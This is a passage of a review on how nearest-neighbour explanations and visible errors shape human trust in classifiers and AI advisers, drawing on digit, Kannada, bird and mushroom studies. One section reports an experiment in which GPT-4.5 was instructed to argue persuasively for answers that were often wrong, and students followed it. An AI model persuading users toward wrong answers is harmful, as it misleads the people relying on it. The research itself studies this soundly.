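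This is evidence that neighbours can change what people think they are looking at, as well as what they think of the classifier. If one participant in twenty changed their mind in the same way about a misread digit, that would account for the whole difference in the second MNIST experiment. However, the tasks are too different to show that this happened. Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, and some participants may have labelled the set of pictures instead of the main one.

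Another study found little sign that examples help people understand errors. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked 631 people to predict which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", a network would give to a photograph. The network was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. Without an explanation, people mostly assumed the network would agree with them, so they predicted its answer well when it was right and badly when it was wrong.

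Some participants saw four example images, two from each category. A program chose them either at random or because they should lead a learner to the network's answer. Overall, people with examples predicted the network's answers no better than people without them. The specially chosen examples helped more than the random ones when the network was right, but not when it was wrong. Saliency maps, by contrast, helped people predict the network's errors but made them somewhat worse at predicting its right answers.

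This need not contradict the Dublin finding that examples affect only errors, because the two groups asked different questions. Yang and colleagues asked participants to predict the network's answer, while the Dublin participants already knew the answer and judged whether it was correct. An example can change how people rate an error without helping them predict one. The photographs also included unfamiliar categories, such as similar breeds of terrier, so people had more to learn about right answers than they do with digits.

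The kind of neighbour shown also affected how people judged errors in a 2025 study by Ford and Keane, which used digits from Kannada, an Indian script that the participants could not read. Errors looked more wrong when participants saw typical members of the predicted class than when they saw COLE-HP's neighbours (2.49 against 2.83), but trust did not change. This fits the idea that people excuse an error when the neighbours look like the query.

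The Dublin group next studied this rating on familiar images in their 2023 work on highlighting parts of images. Kenny and colleagues showed 163 people 32 ImageNet photographs, 24 of them misclassified. Everyone saw neighbours, either with or without a box around an important feature, so the study could test whether the box changed people's ratings but not whether the neighbours had made the errors seem less wrong.

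Overall, the evidence tentatively suggests that examples lead people to excuse the classifier's errors. The MNIST experiments measured a small shift towards agreeing with wrong answers. Neighbours can help people guess a classifier's answers, as in the baseball study, but the MNIST experiments didn't test this.

### Trust fell with the first few errors

Trust depended much more on how many errors people saw. In both experiments that varied the error rate, trust was highest in the group that saw the fewest errors. People who saw more errors also rated the whole system as less correct and less reasonable. In the second experiment, trust was lower at a 30% error rate than at 3%, but little or no lower at 60% than at 30%. Ford and Keane describe the fall in trust as algorithm aversion, a tendency to turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

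The two publications differ on where this fall starts. *Play MNIST For Me!* reports that trust declines as errors rise above 4%, while Kenny and colleagues put the decline at "3% error-levels onwards". These figures are the lowest error rates in the two experiments, not measured thresholds, and the next rates tested were 12% and 30%. At best, the data show that trust fell somewhere between 4% and 12%.

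In practice, this means between one and three errors. The 3% and 4% groups each saw one wrong answer, and no group saw a classifier that was always right, so the experiments can't show whether the first error had already reduced trust. They also can't separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their frequency, because everyone in an experiment saw the same number of images. A person who sees three errors in 25 images might trust the system less than someone who sees three in 100, or they might trust it equally because both remember three errors.

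The questionnaire may contribute to an early fall in trust scores. One of its eight trust statements includes "I can count on it to be correct all the time", which a single error makes false. Another is about whether relying on the tool will produce the right answers. Someone who disagrees with these statements after seeing a few mistakes is accurately reporting what they saw. Hoffman and colleagues also intended the scale for people with considerable experience of a system, but participants saw only 25 or 30 images.

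Lower trust was the right response. Hoffman and colleagues point out that mistrust, like trust, can be justified. If neighbours had kept trust high while the classifier got 18 of 30 digits wrong, the explanation would have done harm. The levelling off is more worrying, because a classifier that is wrong 60% of the time deserves less trust than one that is wrong 30% of the time. Participants may have decided by the ninth error that the system was unreliable, so that further errors did not change their ratings. Alternatively, the more general statements on the scale, such as whether the tool works quickly, may have kept the scores from falling further.

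### Why did the neighbours not change trust?

Kenny and colleagues explain their results through the user's mental model of the system. They distinguish between how explanations affect judgements of single items and how they affect judgements of the whole system. They hold that the neighbours give users some insight into why the network gave a particular answer, which can lead users to judge that answer less harshly. A judgement of the system also has to take in all the other answers, including how many were wrong.

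If a person's opinion of the system were just the average of their ratings of its answers, the neighbours could have raised it only slightly. This estimate takes right answers to be rated 4.8, as in Ford and Keane's study, and wrong answers to be rated 1.62 with unrelated digits and 1.82 with neighbours, as in the second experiment.

| Wrong answers out of 30 | Average with unrelated digits | Average with neighbours |
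|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.69 | 4.70 |
| 9 | 3.85 | 3.91 |
| 18 | 2.89 | 3.01 |

Going from one error to nine lowers the average trust score by more than 0.8 points, while adding neighbours to the nine errors raises it by only 0.06. Even if people carried their milder view of each error over to the whole system, the researchers would have had little chance of seeing it in these scores. So the results do not require separate mechanisms for items and for the system.

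However, averaging cannot fully explain the results. It would have made trust fall by almost another full point between nine and 18 errors, but reported trust levelled off. People's view of the system seems to depend on more than the sum of its answers, which is a reason to treat the two levels separately, as Kenny and colleagues do.

The experiments could also have missed a modest effect on trust. Each compared roughly 80 or 90 people who saw neighbours with a similar number who did not. Groups of this size give about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. If people's ratings of errors varied as much as they did in Ford and Keane's study, the 0.20 difference in correctness was only about 0.3 standard deviations, and the experiments could easily have missed an effect on trust of that size. The results do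 make it unlikely that neighbours greatly increase trust, which many people had hoped explanations would do.

### Each error looked milder when there were more of them

People who saw more errors rated each error as more correct but the whole system as less correct. The averages from different experiments fit this pattern. Among people who saw neighbours, errors were rated 1.40 on average in the third experiment, where at most 28% of answers were wrong, and 1.82 in the second, where up to 60% were. In Ford and Keane's study, with 43% errors, the average was 2.15. These gaps are about twice as large as the effect of the neighbours.

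One possible cause is the choice of images, since a group that sees one error and a group that sees 18 cannot be judging the same set. If the single error in the 3% condition was obvious, such as a clear 8 labelled 3, its rating would be low whatever the error rate. A set of 18 is more likely to include some digits that are hard to read. Each person's score was also based on one rating in the 3% condition, but on an average of 18 in the condition with the most errors. Any claim about the effect of neighbours at realistic error rates has the same weakness, because it would also rest on one error per person.

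Another explanation is a psychological effect called prevalence-induced concept change. When something becomes rare, people may start to apply its name more broadly. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity documents, describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted coloured dots into blue and purple. After blue dots became rare, participants began to call some purplish dots blue. Similarly, people might count a doubtful label as clearly wrong when a classifier's errors are rare, but find the same label acceptable next to worse ones when errors are common.

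This account fits the direction of the MNIST results, but people more typically become reluctant to report something when it is rare, according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, which concerns the detection of cancerous blood cells. Feedback on whether each answer was right can change the direction of this shift. For classifier errors, researchers could separate this explanation from the choice of images by showing every group the same misread digit and changing only the number of other errors. If the digit's rating still rose with the error rate, the other errors would be responsible. If the rating stayed the same, the original results probably arose because the groups judged different digits.

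## How do a system's errors affect trust and use more generally?

In the MNIST experiments, trust fell after people had seen one to three errors. Errors reduce trust and use in many other tasks, but the fall can be gradual, and it may not happen if people never learn which answers were wrong.

### From one error to five

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, varied the number of errors much as the digit studies did, but measured how much people would pay to use an AI tool. They showed 577 US adults the tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded. A program drew a random price, and participants bought the chance at that price only if their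 bid was at least as high, so their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | 50 cents × observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Bids fell steadily, but by much less than the tool's value did. People underpriced the tool most when it worked best. The last column somewhat overstates the tool's value, because participants had to write their own prompts and might have written bad ones. As in the digit experiments, the effect of the first error remains unknown.

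### Errors that nobody points out

People who ask a chatbot for advice often can't check the answer, unlike people judging a digit. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, OpenAI's language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

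In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, and the table shows how many students then adopted the model's answer.

| Experiment | Students learned the right answers? | Model always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
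| Second (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | – | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student felt unsure about. In the third experiment, it was one the student had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, which explains the lower percentages.

A bad record greatly reduced the model's influence when students learned the right answers, but four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect when they did not (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance). Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in a language model and lose it only when they get evidence of errors. Even then, 61% of the students in the first experiment followed a model they knew had been wrong four times out of four when they felt unsure about the question. The researchers estimate that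 about 40% would have switched answers by chance.

The design is extreme, because few real assistants are always wrong and still try to persuade people. But it suggests that trust fell so early in the digit studies because participants could check every answer by looking at the image, which gave them the kind of feedback the students in the second experiment lacked.

### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

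Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people predicted how well business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 such predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. Those who watched or made these predictions saw the true result each time. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

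The model did better than the people in every study. Yet in all four studies that varied what people had seen, those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This held when people predicted how US states ranked by airline passengers, where their errors were almost twice as large as the model's, and when the alternative to the model was a stranger's predictions instead of their own. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human make predictions, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even those 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had not watched it, although in one study the difference was not statistically significant.

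People who watched the model make predictions saw it miss most of the time. In the first study, choosing the model would have earned them an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so fewer than two in ten of its predictions came within five percentiles of the actual result. Their own predictions would have earned $1.38. The studies did not vary the number of errors, so they cannot show whether a few errors would have put people off. The comparison group had only heard that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model. People can reasonably lose some confidence after seeing how such a model performs, but they make a mistake if they then choose a worse forecaster.

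*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite tendency. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included making estimates about a picture and forecasting which songs would be popular. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

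These findings can be reconciled if people start out in favour of an algorithm and turn against it once they see its mistakes. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no predictions were more confident in the model than in themselves (3.04 against 2.70 on a five-point scale). Those who had watched both the model and themselves make predictions were about equally confident in each (2.63 against 2.66). Language models seem to start with a similar advantage. In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

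Researchers also use "algorithm aversion" more loosely, which makes some results hard to compare. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the general public with a sample from the US military academy at West Point, counts every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. The rate was 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the West Point sample, and in both groups rejecting correct advice was more common than accepting wrong advice. But someone may reject correct advice because it looks wrong to them, without having seen the system make any errors.

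### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

A published accuracy figure is usually based on far more cases than one user will see, so it could stop people from reading too much into a few errors, if they believe it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in speed dating would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's and could then change their own. Some heard that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others heard no accuracy figure. Halfway through the 40 predictions, everyone saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

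Before that screen, people who had been told a high figure followed the model more often, although every group saw identical predictions. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the screen, and 1.4% after it.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model was right either 55% or 100% of the time in the first half. When its record was perfect, people still followed it more often if its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%, but stated accuracy made no detectable difference when its record was 55%. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the model's record was 55%, 80% or 100%, and everyone then saw the same predictions. The record affected how often people followed the model, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Stated accuracy also had an effect at every level of observed accuracy, perhaps because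 the two stated figures were further apart than in the second experiment. People never learned which individual predictions had been wrong, so a single summary score was enough to change how much they relied on the model.

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. They saw predictions from an AI described as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. It was the same AI in all three conditions, and it was right on about 93% of the pairs. People's scores did not differ significantly between the conditions. The study had fewer than a twentieth as many participants as the first speed-dating experiment, so it could have missed an effect as large as the one found there.

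Participants often failed to reject the AI's wrong predictions, and on those pairs of photographs they did worse than people did on average without any AI. Part of that gap may be because the pairs the AI gets wrong are also hard for people.

### Which errors people see, and when

Two systems with the same error rate can lose different amounts of trust, because some mistakes are much more obvious than others. Ingram, Moreton and colleagues tested this in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (2021). Their 74 participants saw 160 images, half of them with a wrong label. Half of the images were clear, and the researchers had cropped and blurred the rest. After each image, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 0 to 100 and either kept its label or replaced it.

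| Label and image | Average trust | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Right, clear | 72 | 87% |
| Right, blurred | 51 | 60% |
| Wrong, blurred | 36 | 31% |
| Wrong, clear | 24 | 7% |

Trust was lowest after errors on clear images. Ingram and colleagues cite a similar result from a study of automated baggage scanners. In that study, trust was lowest when the scanner was obviously performing badly and higher when cluttered bags made its performance hard to judge.

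Trust ratings also varied more between images than they should have. Participants were told to rate their trust over the whole experiment. The images came in random order, so on average their experience before a clear error was the same as before a clear success. The 48-point gap must therefore come mostly from the image they had just seen. A rating collected after every item is partly a judgement of that item, even if the question is about the system.

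Blurring makes an image harder to label and an error harder to notice, so it is unclear which effect protects trust. The diagram experiment helps separate the two because its participants knew when the tool had failed. Some saw it fail on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complex ones. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on the simplest diagrams to reduce trust more, but the average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that was not statistically significant. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small effect, perhaps as large as that of two extra errors. Anthis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate if it failed on tasks described as easy.

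Four experiments by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, give stronger evidence that the visibility of errors matters. They define a blatant mistake as one that even people with little expertise confidently recognize. Such mistakes put people off more than equally wrong ones that were harder to spot, both for a model that estimated quantities and for a language model that solved reasoning problems. People also avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided an algorithm. Part of the apparent prejudice against algorithms may therefore be a dislike of obvious mistakes, whoever makes them.

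By this definition, most misread digits are blatant mistakes. The digit experiments may therefore show errors reducing trust more than they would in a task where errors are subtle. If real users notice only the worst mistakes, they might lose less trust than the true error rate justifies.

The choice of cases in a demonstration can also change how much people trust the same model. Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2023), in *Caution to the Exemplars*, showed 320 people a model's explanations for ambiguous cases, where human raters disagreed about the right label, and unambiguous cases, where they agreed. Unambiguous cases increased trust if the explanations were plausible. If the explanations were highly implausible, unambiguous cases made the problem easier to notice, and trust fell. An auditor who sees only ambiguous cases might therefore miss a bad explanation that would be obvious on an unambiguous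 one.

People can also come to over-rely on a system that is right at first, even when they have learned from accurate feedback. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2018 face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann in which people first completed a round where every prediction was right and they received feedback on their own performance. They came to rely on the predictions more, and made more mistakes when wrong predictions followed.

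### When stated trust and behaviour differ

Trust questionnaires are easy to give, and researchers sometimes use them to predict what people will do. This would have worked in the speed-dating experiments, where people's reported trust rose and fell with how often they followed the model. In other studies, reported trust did not match how often people followed the model.

In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students never learned the right answers, but they suspected more errors from a model that was always wrong than from one that was always right. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often the model had been wrong at 4.0 and 3.0, respectively. They still adopted the two models' final answers about equally often, 89% and 90% of the time.

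Dietvorst and colleagues found a mismatch in the other direction. Among people who were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human, especially if they had watched the model. People generally chose the model only when they were more confident in it than in the human. A questionnaire about confidence in the model alone would not have revealed this, because people's choices also depended on the alternative.

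The same may be true of the first mismatch. Students who felt unsure of their own answer had little reason to prefer it, even to advice they doubted. An exploratory analysis by Yin and colleagues also found that, after the feedback screen, people tended to trust the model more if its score was higher than their own, unless the model had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. If this explanation is right, a classifier that is right 96% of the time could seem useless for reading digits but very useful for a task that people get right only half the time.

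Personality can also affect how much people say they trust a system without affecting how they use it. In the image-labelling study by Ingram and colleagues, people who said they tended to trust machines reported slightly more trust in the classifier after it mislabelled images, but they were no more likely than others to keep the wrong labels.

In a smaller example from the diagram study, people gave lower ratings of how much AI would help them after it failed on easy diagrams than after it failed on hard ones, but they did not bid significantly less. The ratings differed by only 0.09 points, and people's opinions may have to change more before they lower their bids.

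In the Dublin group's results, therefore, a fall in questionnaire trust does not show how many of the classifier's answers people would have rejected. Neighbours had no effect on trust, but they may still have affected reliance.

### Winning trust back

Letting people adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts, even slightly, can make them more willing to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found this in three studies in which people chose between their own forecasts and the algorithm's, and earned money for accuracy.

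Extra information about each answer has had less effect. Ingram and colleagues showed the classifier's confidence as a colour, a percentage or a bar graph. Although 93% of participants preferred one of these displays to the plain version, average trust did not differ significantly (45 to 47 with a display, 45 without). In a third experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 75 people saw the AI's estimate of how similar the two faces were. They became more certain of their decisions and did marginally better overall, but were no better at rejecting wrong predictions.

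People had good reason to return to the forecasting model, because it forecast better than they did and they lost money by avoiding it, but users have no such reason to return to a classifier that performs worse than they do.

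## What happens when users do not know the subject matter?

People often use a classifier because they can't make the judgement themselves, so they can't spot its mistakes the way anyone who reads digits can spot a misread 8. In 2022 Ford and Keane recreated this situation by showing English speakers digits in the Indian script Kannada. Each of the network's answers came with three nearest neighbours as examples, but people still missed most of the mistakes. In 2025 the same two researchers chose the examples differently, which helped a little.

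### The same task in an unfamiliar script

Each of the 96 participants judged 21 MNIST digits in one block and 21 Kannada digits in another. Before each block, they saw an average image of every digit with its name and read that people write the symbols in different ways. The network was wrong on 9 of the 21 images in each block. Both ratings in the table run from 1 to 5.

| Network's answer | Correctness rating | Judged correctly | Helpfulness of neighbours | Seconds per image |
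|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, right | 4.80 | almost 100% | 4.77 | 11.5 |
| MNIST, wrong | 2.15 | 77% | 3.49 | 15.4 |
| Kannada, right | 4.26 | 90% | 4.37 | 13.3 |
| Kannada, wrong | 3.15 | 43% | 3.71 | 15.4 |

The average rating of a Kannada error was close to 3, the middle of the scale. The column "Judged correctly" uses the same cut-offs as the earlier MNIST figures (4 or 5 to accept an answer, 1 or 2 to reject it) and also seems to leave out neutral ratings. Right Kannada answers received about 55 neutral ratings, compared with 8 for right MNIST answers. Neutral ratings were probably even more common for Kannada errors, since people were less sure about them. Counting every neutral rating as a missed error would lower the 43%.

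People rejected 43% of the network's wrong answers, which is less than a coin toss would achieve. They tended to accept the network's answers, but they accepted 90% of the right ones and only 57% of the wrong ones, so they could tell right from wrong to some extent.

People spent about two seconds longer on Kannada errors than on correct Kannada answers, so something about the errors slowed at least some of them down. They spent as long on Kannada errors as on MNIST errors, but spotted far fewer of the Kannada ones. They also rated the neighbours of Kannada errors as slightly more helpful than those of MNIST errors. This would make sense if people call examples helpful when the examples agree with their own verdict, because more people had accepted the Kannada errors. A developer who relied on helpfulness ratings would not learn from them that users were missing most of the mistakes.

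Trust did not differ significantly between the two scripts, which surprised Ford and Keane. The result is less surprising if trust depends on the errors people notice. The percentages in the table imply that a typical participant rejected about seven of the 21 MNIST answers and about five of the 21 Kannada answers (including one that was right). In the earlier MNIST experiments, most of the fall in trust came with the first few errors. Both numbers are well past that point, so a difference of two rejected answers might have had little effect on the questionnaire scores.

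### Did the examples fail, or was the task just hard?

Ford and Keane conclude that the neighbours helped people judge right answers in the unfamiliar script but did not help them identify errors. Their experiment cannot support either claim, because it had no group without neighbours. People struggled despite having these examples, but they might have spotted fewer or more of the Kannada errors without them.

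It is also hard to say how much of the difficulty came from unfamiliarity, because the Kannada and MNIST errors came from separate networks as well as different scripts. Ford and Keane matched the two sets of images on structural similarity, which measures how closely an image resembles the average image of its class. But two digits can be equally similar to their class averages even if a reader of the script could easily read only one of them. Testing Kannada readers on the same images would have shown how many of the errors were visible to someone who knew the digits.

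Unfamiliarity is still the most likely main cause. Ford and Keane review perception research that repeatedly finds visual expertise does not carry over to new material. For instance, fingerprint examiners match prints faster and more accurately than novices, but do no better with upside-down faces. Experience reading 6s and 9s should likewise help little with Kannada digits.

### Why the nearest neighbours make an error look right

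People who read a script know how far each symbol can vary before it becomes a different one. An English speaker accepts a 2 with a loop at the bottom as a 2, and knows that closing the upper part as well would make it an 8. Someone new to Kannada doesn't know whether a wobble in a stroke is an accident of handwriting or the feature that separates two digits. Ford and Keane illustrate this by printing the standard Kannada 3, *mūru*, next to three handwritten symbols. One of the three is a different digit, and a newcomer is unlikely to know which.

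People without this knowledge can still compare the query with the three examples, but COLE-HP's examples tend to look like the query whether or not the answer is right. With the 6 misread as a 0, someone who had never seen either digit would see four similar shapes, three of them labelled 0, and would reasonably conclude that the fourth was a 0 too.

Participants in the Kannada study did better than this strategy would allow. They may have remembered the average images from the start of the block, or the neighbours of the errors may have been slightly less similar to the query.

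### Choosing typical examples instead

Ford and Keane designed Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection (FGNS) to show typical members of the predicted class, so that a query from another class looks out of place beside them. They were encouraged by Delaney and colleagues' finding that people who explain a misclassified image by redrawing it make larger changes than programs do and end up closer to a typical member of the class.

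The method first works out which parts of the image matter for each class, and then ranks the training images by how typical they are in those parts:

1. Take 1,000 training images of a class. For each one, use LIME to find the patches of the image that most affect the network's answer.
2. Pool the patches from all these images, and keep the ones that recur.
3. Blank out each remaining patch across many images of the class, and measure how much the network's confidence changes. Discard patches that make little difference. (This step uses SAGE, a method for measuring the importance of a feature over a whole dataset.)
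4. Sort the patches into seven groups by shape and keep the most important one from each group. Drop any that overlap almost completely.
5. Build a prototype of the class by taking the median brightness of each pixel over all its training images.
6. When a query arrives, compare the training images of the predicted class with the prototype inside the chosen patches, and show the three that match it best.

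The comparison in the last step uses a loss, where a lower value means a more typical image:

loss(N) = ρ · ( ‖M₁ ⊙ (N − P)‖² + ‖M₂ ⊙ (N − P)‖² + … )

N is the candidate image and P is the prototype. Each mask M is 1 inside one patch and 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel, so differences outside the patches become zero. The squared double bars give the sum of the squared differences that remain. The constant ρ, which Ford and Keane set to 1, multiplies every loss equally, so it does not affect the ranking.

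For example, the standard form of *nālku*, the Kannada 4, has a clear gap between its top curve and its final stroke. Suppose one patch covers that gap. One candidate keeps the gap but is a little faint, so it differs from the prototype by 0.2 at 20 pixels in the patch. Its loss is 20 × 0.2² = 0.8. Another candidate, whose final stroke runs into the curve, might differ by 0.9 at only 8 pixels, but its loss is 8 × 0.9² ≈ 6.5. FGNS therefore ranks the first candidate higher. If the network mistakes another digit that has no gap for a *nālku*, the user sees three examples that all have the gap.

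The formula does not include the query. The query determines only which class the examples come from, unless the program first narrows the candidates to images near the query. The paper is unclear about this, describing FGNS in one place as re-ranking the query's neighbours and in another as ranking every training image in the predicted class. If the second description is right, every image that the network classifies as a 4 will be shown with the same three 4s as examples.

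That would make FGNS more like a reference chart than an explanation of a particular decision. A chart may be what a newcomer needs to check an answer. It would be less useful to an engineer looking for faults in the training data, because FGNS would show plain ovals rather than the zeros that resemble 6s.

Ford and Keane compared FGNS with COLE-HP on 50 right and 50 wrong classifications. FGNS chose examples farther from the query (average distance 6.87, against 4.92) and closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55). The second result follows almost directly from the loss, which rewards closeness to the prototype. The comparison confirms that the method works as designed, but only a user study could show whether typical examples are more useful.

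### What typical examples changed

Ford and Keane showed 98 English speakers 36 examples of six Kannada digits that the network often confused. The network had misclassified half of the examples. One group saw COLE-HP's neighbours and the other saw FGNS's.

| | COLE-HP | FGNS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of right answers (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Rating of wrong answers (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Answers judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
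| Answers judged incorrectly | 21% | 17% |
| Seconds per image | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The percentages in each column add up to less than 100, presumably because of neutral ratings. The difference of 0.34 in the rating of errors is about 0.6 standard deviations, larger than any effect the MNIST experiments found for neighbours. The effect on decisions is modest, since five percentage points of 36 images is about two more images judged correctly per person. Right answers got almost the same ratings in both groups, so most of this gain probably came from the 18 errors.

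People with FGNS also worked almost three seconds faster per image, perhaps because typical digits are easier to compare with the query. If FGNS showed the same three examples each time a class came up, people may also have learned them and stopped looking so closely.

Users again did not rate the examples that led to better judgements as significantly more helpful, and the choice of method made no significant difference to their trust or satisfaction. Both groups found the examples less helpful for errors (3.27 with COLE-HP, 3.11 with FGNS) than for right answers. Ford and Keane suggest that the unchanged trust may be a good thing, which seems reasonable because the classifier was wrong on half of the images.

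As in 2022, the study had no group without examples. It shows that typical examples are better than close ones, but not that either is better than no examples. Close neighbours made errors look milder in the MNIST experiments, so the advantage of FGNS might come from removing a harmful influence. A demanding comparison would be a group that saw only the query, with a chart of the standard digits kept on the screen. If that group did as well as the FGNS group, there would be no need to compute patches and losses.

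The ratings also depend heavily on the choice of images. People who saw the same kind of explanation, COLE-HP's neighbours, rated Kannada errors at 3.15 in the first study and 2.83 in the second, a gap nearly as wide as the one between the two methods. The comparison within the second study is still fair because both groups saw the same queries, but a different set of errors might have produced a larger or smaller benefit.

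Kannada digits also suit FGNS unusually well because they are centred and similar in size, so the median of thousands of them is still a recognizable digit. The median of thousands of dog photographs taken from all angles would be a blur. Ford and Keane acknowledge that the method may work less well on natural images, and that measuring the importance of patches over a whole dataset takes a lot of computation.

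Ford's doctoral thesis, *Effects of Error & Expertise on Example-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), proposes another remedy, the Altered Neighbours Method. It adapts the usual nearest-neighbour explanations to help people who know little about the subject deal with a system's errors.

### Experts can be misled too

Knowing the subject does not fully protect people from persuasive examples. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) used a test to divide participants into experts on birds, who averaged 84%, and non-experts, who averaged 39%. Each participant identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was right about six. For 42 of the experts and 25 of the non-experts, the explanation was the three most similar training photographs, which did not always show the species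 the AI had named.

Experts who had identified a bird correctly often changed their answer after the AI gave a wrong one. They kept their own answer 57% of the time when the photographs did not match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time when all three photographs showed the species the AI had named. COLE-HP's neighbours nearly always match the network's answer, so its users would nearly always see matching examples.

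When the AI was right, people who had misidentified a bird were less likely to switch to its correct answer if the photographs were mismatched. The drop was 26 percentage points for non-experts and 16 for experts, though the result for experts was only weakly significant. A mismatch seems to have worked like a low confidence score, making people more sceptical of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. That is useful only if mismatches are more common when the AI is wrong. The matched and mismatched photographs were also shown with different birds, so some of these gaps may reflect how hard particular birds were to identify.

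Morrison and colleagues found no significant effect of matching photographs on non-experts when the AI was wrong, but their data were unlikely to show one. The reported scores imply that the 25 non-experts had correctly identified only about 8% of the birds (25 of 300) by themselves. The AI was also right about some of those, so there were very few cases in which its wrong answer could have led a non-expert to abandon a correct one.

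With the AI's answers and photographs, experts identified 55% of the birds and non-experts 43%. The AI itself identified 50%, so the non-experts would have scored higher if they had always accepted its answers.

### When examples did help novices

Three studies in Austria did include groups without explanations, and their results are more encouraging than the Kannada ones. Participants decided which mushrooms were safe to pick for a stew, with help from an app that listed the likely species and whether each was edible. The researchers aimed at a broad public and assumed no knowledge of mushrooms, according to their account of the project, *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*.

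In the first study, which had 410 participants, some people saw the app's predictions along with similar training images and a Grad-CAM map, a kind of saliency map. They made significantly more correct decisions than those who saw only the predictions. The researchers found the same benefit when they repeated the experiment at an arts festival, where 328 visitors hunted for model mushrooms in an artificial forest. The repeat did not reproduce some of the first study's findings about stated trust.

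In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues then tested similar images (nearest neighbours) and saliency maps separately in a study of 501 people. The similar images improved decisions the most. Festival visitors had already said they mostly looked at the similar images, and many had trouble making sense of the saliency maps.

The benefit varied by mushroom. Before the study, the researchers had sorted the explanations into those that made the AI's answer look reasonable and those that raised doubts about it. Neighbours were most useful when they made a right answer look reasonable or raised doubts about a wrong one. On the two mushrooms where the AI was wrong and the neighbours raised doubts, people who saw neighbours did much better than those who didn't. Two images are not many, but the pattern agrees with the bird study and with the reasoning behind FGNS.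 Examples help people catch an error when they visibly conflict with the AI's answer, and COLE-HP tends to choose examples that avoid such a conflict.

People who know less have more to gain from any competent advice, so a gain among novices is not by itself evidence that examples help. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with and without a model's list of probabilities. They saw no example images. The least competent clinicians improved by 17%, the middle group by 12% and the most competent by 6%. As a group, the clinicians scored 0.80 with the model's help, no better than the model alone at 0.81. In the mushroom studies, the control groups already had the AI's predictions, so the examples must have added something.

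Written explanations also seem most useful to people who cannot check an answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged a language model's answers to problems and said whether they could have solved each one. They were most accurate on problems they knew how to solve when they saw the answer alone, but all the explanations tested improved their accuracy on problems they could not solve. As the Kannada results show, this benefit depends on the explanation. An argument that sounds equally good for right and wrong answers would help no more than a neighbour that always looks like the query.

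### What novices need to know

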